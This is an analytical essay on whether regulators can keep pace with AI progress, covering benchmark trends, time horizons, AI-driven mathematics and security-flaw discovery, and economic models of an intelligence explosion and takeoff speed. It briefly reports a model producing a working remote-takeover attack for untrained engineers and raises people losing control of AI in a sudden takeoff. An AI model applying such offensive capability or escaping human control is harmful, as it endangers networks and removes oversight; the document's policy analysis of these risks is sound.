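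Political agreement may be the hardest part of a review to speed up. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser favour regulation based on continuous learning, but they concede in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that consensus is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

American agencies can issue a rule without prior comment and waive the waiting period if they find "good cause", such as a public health emergency. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. They issued 55 expedited rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them. They usually asked for comments afterwards, which suits adaptive regulation. The shortcut shortens the legal process, but an agency still has to notice the problem, have authority over it and know what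 to order.

In the three-year example, suppose AI makes detection and analysis ten times faster. Those two stages shrink from 15 months to 1.5, and L falls from 36 months to 22.5. If the same technology also doubles the pace of AI progress, AI advances as much in those 22.5 months as it would have in 45 months at the earlier pace. That exceeds the original 36 months of progress, so the government is further behind despite responding much faster. Even instant detection and analysis would leave 21 months of decision, legal process and compliance, unless the government waives some of those steps or completes them before the signpost appears.

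## Has AI progress been gradual so far?

A slow regulator can keep up with a technology that improves steadily, so the record of AI progress matters as much as the length of the legal process. Overall AI capability has risen fairly smoothly, although nearly twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before. Individual skills have improved much more abruptly. In about a year, AI went from contributing occasionally to mathematics to solving some of the field's most famous problems.

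### Jumps in other technologies

One way to judge how likely a jump in AI progress is would be to look at how often other technologies have jumped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 historical trends, including the height of the tallest structures, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives.

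For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken a hundred years, so the invention came 95 years early. They counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and anything more than a hundred years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

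*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused discontinuities, but only ten that caused large and robust ones. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

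Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a discontinuity. One was the rise in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was progress in image recognition. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, did not count as a discontinuity, but the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

This is mildly reassuring, but the ten-year threshold is too high to be of much use to a regulator. If AI made three years of progress overnight, the study would not count it as a discontinuity, but a government that needs three years to respond would have lost all of that time.

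Jumps also often came with faster progress. When physicists found a material in 1987 that superconducts at a much higher temperature, the record temperature jumped by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and the yearly gain then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Grace suspects that in such cases the change in growth rate is the more basic event and the jump is its beginning.

Some jumps came from steady progress that had gone unnoticed. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not fly far enough to cross the ocean. Once they could, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled. Grace points out that anyone who followed the separate trends for intercontinental missiles could plausibly have predicted a similar jump in 1957.

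### Sudden scores from steady improvement

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored close to zero or no better than chance. Scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. The paper called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

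*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of these leaps came from how researchers had scored the tests. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden gains became smooth.

For example, suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Suppose also that the per-step error rate halves every year.

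| Year | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 8% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 73% |

The model improves gradually, but someone who tests only the whole task sees it almost never succeed in year 1 and succeed more than half the time three years later.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a score exaggerates how suddenly the model changed. The sudden rise in the score can still matter to a regulator, because harm often depends on completing the whole task. If breaking into a hospital's network takes 50 steps, an attacker gains little from a model that reliably fails at one of them, and the danger begins when the whole attack starts to work.

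In year 1, a regulator could have predicted the later rise by measuring accuracy on each step. The forecast would be rough, since real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many steps an attack needs. But it would give much more warning than waiting for the first complete success.

### One score for many skills

Single benchmarks make poor long-term measures, because new models soon get nearly everything right. A capability index combines many of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

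Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a similar index that covers only mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, which lets it compare an old model that took easy tests with a new one that took hard tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The points have no natural meaning, so a ten-point gain does not correspond to any fixed gain in usefulness or danger.

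Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI rose 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. The individual scores look a lot like a plateau followed by a burst, though the margins of error are wide, especially for the older models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had reached only 126.6. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3.

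Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned about that pattern. During a plateau, politicians relax and stop believing the people who warned them. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, so progress can be explosive when it resumes. Leicht's article appeared in August 2024, four months after the faster trend began, according to Epoch AI's later dating.

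It takes time to detect an acceleration, because the first few models on a new trend could be flukes. Epoch AI published its fuller test in April 2026, two years after the change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of capability, then checked which best predicted the later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon). The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so progress both jumped and accelerated.

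Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. This test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the difference from the other three measures, where progress did accelerate, may be real. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress may have accelerated less in skills that are harder to check.

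### Time horizons

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that an early 2026 update confirmed a faster trend since 2024, which METR had earlier suggested from only six models. Its title gives the new pace as tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

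This difference compounds during a regulatory response. In three years at the old pace, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 180 hours, or roughly a month of work. At eightfold annual growth, it would reach about 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. A METR researcher explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, with a time horizon of about five hours, the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 to 14 hours. Forecasts the researcher had made a month before the post already looked much too conservative.

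The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon.

The required success rate matters even more. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 could handle 14-hour tasks half the time, but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Real work also tends to be messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

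Tests also become too easy for strong models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Their update for METR included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

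### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a recent jump in general capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the ECI, often called the AECI, that includes internal benchmarks. Earlier models' scores had followed a straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above it.

The estimated speedup depends on where the old trend ends. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two calculations by Anthropic. If the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it starts with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. The later start leaves only two months of progress to measure, so a single strong model has far more influence on the result.

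Scores read off Anthropic's chart rise by about eight points in two months, from roughly 153 to 161, which would have taken about six months at the earlier pace. A growth rate of 67.4 points a year would instead imply a rise of about eleven points, or more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Forecasting AI Futures suspects that its own reading of the chart may be off. On the lower estimate, Mythos Preview arrived about four months earlier than the previous pace would imply.

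Commentators have offered several explanations:

- **A larger model.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times larger. If Anthropic had increased its training compute unusually fast, it could not keep doing so, and progress would slow again. An outside estimate of about 10²⁷ operations, however, is close to what the industry's long-term trend would predict.
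- **Catching up.** Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the ECI. When Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview fell roughly on the industry's trend. Forecasting AI Futures found an apparent error in the conversion.
- **A company-tuned index.** Anthropic may work harder on the skills that its internal benchmarks test. Todd's best guess is that its index contains more coding and other tasks that a model carries out independently. This could inflate the jump, although Todd considers those skills the most relevant to automating AI research.
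- **AI assistance.** Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot check this.

Todd's favoured explanations are a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or a larger model. Catching up could still involve a real jump, because Anthropic's models can rise above their own trend while the industry's best model stays on its trend. A regulator would care about both trends, since a company's safeguards have to keep pace with its own models.

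Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. This is only weak evidence of a one-off jump because, according to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus series, so Opus 4.7 was not its successor. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled (discussed in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), which makes an acceleration look more likely than it did that spring.

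Four months is not much for a yearly review to handle. But hacking, the skill that caused most of the alarm about Mythos Preview, is obscured in the index. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways to take over other computers remotely, and woke up to a complete, working attack.

### The 2026 wave in mathematics

Mathematics has changed even faster. Thomas Bloom runs an online catalogue of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" on the site in the 20 months to August 2025, which gives a baseline of between five and six a month. Mathematicians had solved some of the 111 problems years earlier, but nobody had updated the list.

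In spring 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes a description of the result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent problem central to its subfield.

In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The results spanned most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% were counterexamples. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on its premium chatbot service. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about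 the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that in mid-2025 the headline news was AI matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the time the post appeared in December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

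Careful observers had little warning. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of discovery across many fields. It found three problems from well-known lists of open problems that were solved with AI that year, and considered this weak evidence of acceleration. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, as out of AI's reach. A regulator who relied on either assessment would have been badly out of date by the end of November.

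The 50-step example suggests one reason for the surprise. A problem counts as open until someone solves all of it, so models could have been getting steadily closer for years without reducing the number of open problems. The amount of computing needed probably mattered too, because once a model can solve hard problems with a few hours of computing each, its owner can try thousands of them at once.

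### How a smooth average hides a sudden change

An index can rise smoothly even when the skills it measures change abruptly. If one score in a simple average of 37 benchmarks jumps from 10% to 90% while the others stay the same, the average rises by only about two percentage points. If different skills jump at different times, the average may appear to rise steadily. The ECI uses a more complicated formula, but it also dilutes a change in a single skill.

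The August survey found this kind of unevenness. Seven measures of how efficiently programs run showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. AI companies may be making such improvements without publishing them, so the public record could understate this progress.

The discovery of security flaws, by contrast, had sped up sharply. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Researchers had confirmed that AI found 18 of them. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Part of the increase may have come from people spending much more money on the search.

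The harm had not risen as quickly. The number of newly disclosed flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks was 10% higher. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap may close.

An overall index is most useful to a regulator for estimating m, the general pace of progress, but it is poor at warning of a particular danger. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to test hacking directly, including the separate steps of an attack, because AI systems can improve at those steps for a long time before one first completes a whole attack.

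## Could automated AI research make progress accelerate sharply?

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In some, years of progress happen within a few months, while in others research speeds up for a while and then slows. The results differ mainly because the models assume different values for a few quantities that nobody has measured well, so a sharp acceleration is plausible but far from certain. The milder scenarios also matter to regulators, because several of them would still unfold much faster than a three-year regulatory response.

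### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Inside an AI company, the loop would work roughly like this:

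1. The company puts its best model to work on research: writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.
2. Many copies of the model work at once, so the company has far more research labour than its human staff could supply.
3. This workforce finds better algorithms, training data and methods sooner than people would have.
4. The company uses those improvements to build a new model that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both.
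5. The new model replaces the old one, and the same chips now supply more and better research labour.

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed.

Automation could greatly expand the AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies now. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models,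 and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to use all of that capacity.

A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. For example, better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, but people have still done most of the design work. AI research could be different if AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, because each improvement would then speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

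### When does the loop speed up?

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the percentage gain per month:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. With a fixed group of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

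Full automation makes E grow with A, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers if software becomes twice as efficient. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the extra labour and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

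Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed for training.

| Doublings completed | Software quality compared with the start | Length of the latest doubling | Total time | Pace compared with the start |
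|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 128 times | 26 days | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 15 days | 17 months | 11 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Because each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months. In theory, software quality would therefore become infinite within 19 months of full automation, before a two-year review would begin. At a yearly review in month 12, progress would be less than three times as fast as at the start, and the next review, in month 24, would come too late.

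The equation reaches infinity at month 19, which is impossible in reality, so it must stop describing AI research before then. After the ninth doubling, all the remaining doublings would have to happen within about seven weeks. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Eventually r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, although nobody knows how far away those limits are. The early rows of the table are therefore more believable than the last ones.

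The 17-month figure also depends on an unusual value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord describes the standard model as keeping λ at or below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have trouble coordinating. With λ set to 1 and r left at 1.39, the pace would rise tenfold in about 23 months, and the theoretical limit would move to nearly 26 months. However, the example starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate speedup from having millions of extra researchers.

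### How well do researchers know r?

The estimates behind the example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with how fast research effort, measured by the number of published papers, had grown. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9.

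The uncertainty is much wider than that range suggests. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they include both an explosion and a fizzle. Small changes in r have large effects, as the same equation shows if λ stays at 1.40 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months:

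| r | Time for software quality to double nine times | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 11 years | Never |
| 1 | About 3.4 years | Never |
| 1.07 | About 2.7 years | About 5.5 years |
| 1.39 | About 1.4 years | About 1.4 years |

The published estimates of r could be too high. The data come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, similar discoveries might become rarer.

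Other problems push the estimates down, so the true value of r could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, though one brilliant researcher may achieve things that many mediocre ones cannot. They leave out academic research too, which contributes to company software and has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would lower the growth rate of total research effort, so the same software progress would imply a higher r.

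Counting papers can give an estimate that is too high or too low, and Ho and Whitfill tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending and staff. If software progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put annual growth, in logarithmic units, at 1.1 for software quality, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight among the inputs. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

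A newer estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines: efficiency, the amount of research a chip can supply on tasks AI already does, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs far less compute for the tasks it does, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

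An explosion therefore requires both kinds of returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns, based partly on METR's time horizons, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from these uncertainties, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. The share was zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data could change the result considerably.

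The 49% is the share of simulations in which growth keeps accelerating, however slightly, with no increase in chips or human staff. A return of 1.07 counts as an explosion under this definition, even though the table above suggests that reaching a tenfold pace could then take more than five years. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which may be the most serious obstacle.

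### Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea in AI research often means training a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the chips needed for these experiments from those that run the automated researchers and those that train the next model. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the self-improvement loop. Even a million automated researchers would be of limited use if most of them were waiting for chips to run their experiments.

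Whether this stops an explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Better researchers might design smaller experiments, or they might still need to try their ideas on very large models. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

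Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily make the substitution should respond by using much more computing power per employee.

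In their basic version, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace computing power quite easily. The estimate fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so that each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. In that case, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help either, because they stretch the computing power for experiments and for the largest models equally. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

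The data, 27 yearly observations, cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it.

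Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which extra labour always helps but computing power supplies about two-thirds of the combined research input. If computing power is fixed, r is multiplied by the remaining third, which lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. How far labour can replace computing power may therefore matter more than the remaining uncertainty about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

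Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies similar reasoning to a smaller speedup. Its best guess is that if every employee worked four times as fast, with the same computing power for experiments, software would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Since larger training runs also drive about a third of AI progress, overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. The post treats these weights as quite uncertain, but they show why AI progress can speed up much less than staff productivity does.

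A bottleneck could prevent an explosion in AI progress and still allow a large acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a version of the economists' argument in which labour and computing power complement each other. In that version, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Economists can fairly call that a bottleneck, but if a regulator needed three years to respond, software would meanwhile advance as much as it would have in about 90 years at the old pace.

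### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of this text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this limit by training models through trial and error. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an automated researcher can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less, since a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. An acceleration could therefore start in programming and AI research and reach other fields much later.

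Some parts of research may also still require people. Suppose AI completes 90% of a project instantly, but the remaining 10% takes people as long as before. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and further improvements to the automated part can't shorten it. Finishing any sooner would require automating more of the remaining work.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. In their model, which covers the wider economy as well as AI research, advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

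There is only weak evidence that AI research meets the condition that result identifies. Tadepalli's high estimate for capability returns gives some support to the expectation of an explosion, but it assumes that time horizons on METR's tasks are informative about AI research as a whole. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks will slow the rest of the work.

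### Waiting for the next model

Large training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. So either most of the later improvements would have to come without training a new model from scratch, or each new model would have to be several doublings better than the last.

Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it matters more than the usual equations suggest. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. If each trip takes some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period. Capability can then grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite at a particular date. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

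Ord considers that very unlikely. Some loops are short, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, but they improve only a small part of the whole and would probably soon stop producing gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the delay before an improvement feeds back into research separately from the strength of the feedback, because the effects of a strong loop can take a while to appear if the delay is long.

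Progress could accelerate sharply even if each new model took a minimum time to develop. Suppose a new model takes three months, and successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times better than the ones before. After a year, the software is 1,024 times better, but there have been only four new models to observe. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do, and adaptive regulation depends on that kind of learning.

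The sequence Ord considers more likely starts with today's exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until progress levels off as it approaches some limit. Ord warns that even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration could be dangerous.

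It would also be hard to tell in advance which path AI was on. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next. An r above 1 this year is evidence for acceleration, but r could still fall later.

### Too many researchers at once

Adding researchers helps only if there is separate work for them to do. The standard model puts no upper limit on how much work can be done in parallel, which implies that a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably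 several times over.

AI research is also hard to divide into parallel work. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are available. Automated researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. They may coordinate much better than people, since a new copy can start with all the information the others have, but copies of one model also tend to miss the same things.

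Besides the usual two quantities, Trammell considers how quickly better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If this number grows as fast as the automated workforce, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

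Hardly anyone has studied which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this at a realistic scale, an r above 1 is weaker evidence for an explosion than it first appears.

### Sudden, continuous or slow?

AI researchers disagree about how these forces will balance. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes them as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In a large survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, accepts that an explosion is a natural extrapolation from what happens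 inside the laboratories, but expects broad, steady gains instead.

"Takeoff" often refers to the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about recursive self-improvement since 2001, expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks an AI system could seem manageable until it becomes good enough at improving itself, and then pass human ability before outsiders can react. He often points to human evolution. A human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design, but humans can do vastly more.

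Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expects a fast but continuous takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, other people will have built slightly weaker versions that are already speeding up research and the economy. In a 2018 essay, he proposed testing this by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would be obvious to everyone.

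Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that fast progress in the laboratory would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products and adopting them. Companies have to reorganise their work, and hospitals and other safety-critical institutions have good reasons to move cautiously. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too.

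The fairly smooth rise in overall AI capability so far fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about a stage that AI research has not yet reached, so past progress provides little evidence about whether he is right. Individual skills such as mathematics have also already improved very abruptly. The slow-diffusion view has some support from cybersecurity, where attacks have lagged behind the discovery of new flaws.

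In a sudden takeoff, adaptive regulation would fail when it was most needed. Regulators would have little or no warning, so only safeguards already in place could help. Reviewing the rules afterwards would be pointless if people had lost control of the system.

A continuous takeoff would give regulators warning signs, but they could still respond too late. The curve in the 17-month example has no jumps. Suppose a regulator notices that the pace of progress has doubled, which happens after nine or ten months, and responds within another six. By the time the new rule takes effect, the pace is more than five times what it was at the start. Christiano's position is therefore much less reassuring for a legislature than the word "continuous" suggests, unless officials act on early signs or already have a response prepared.

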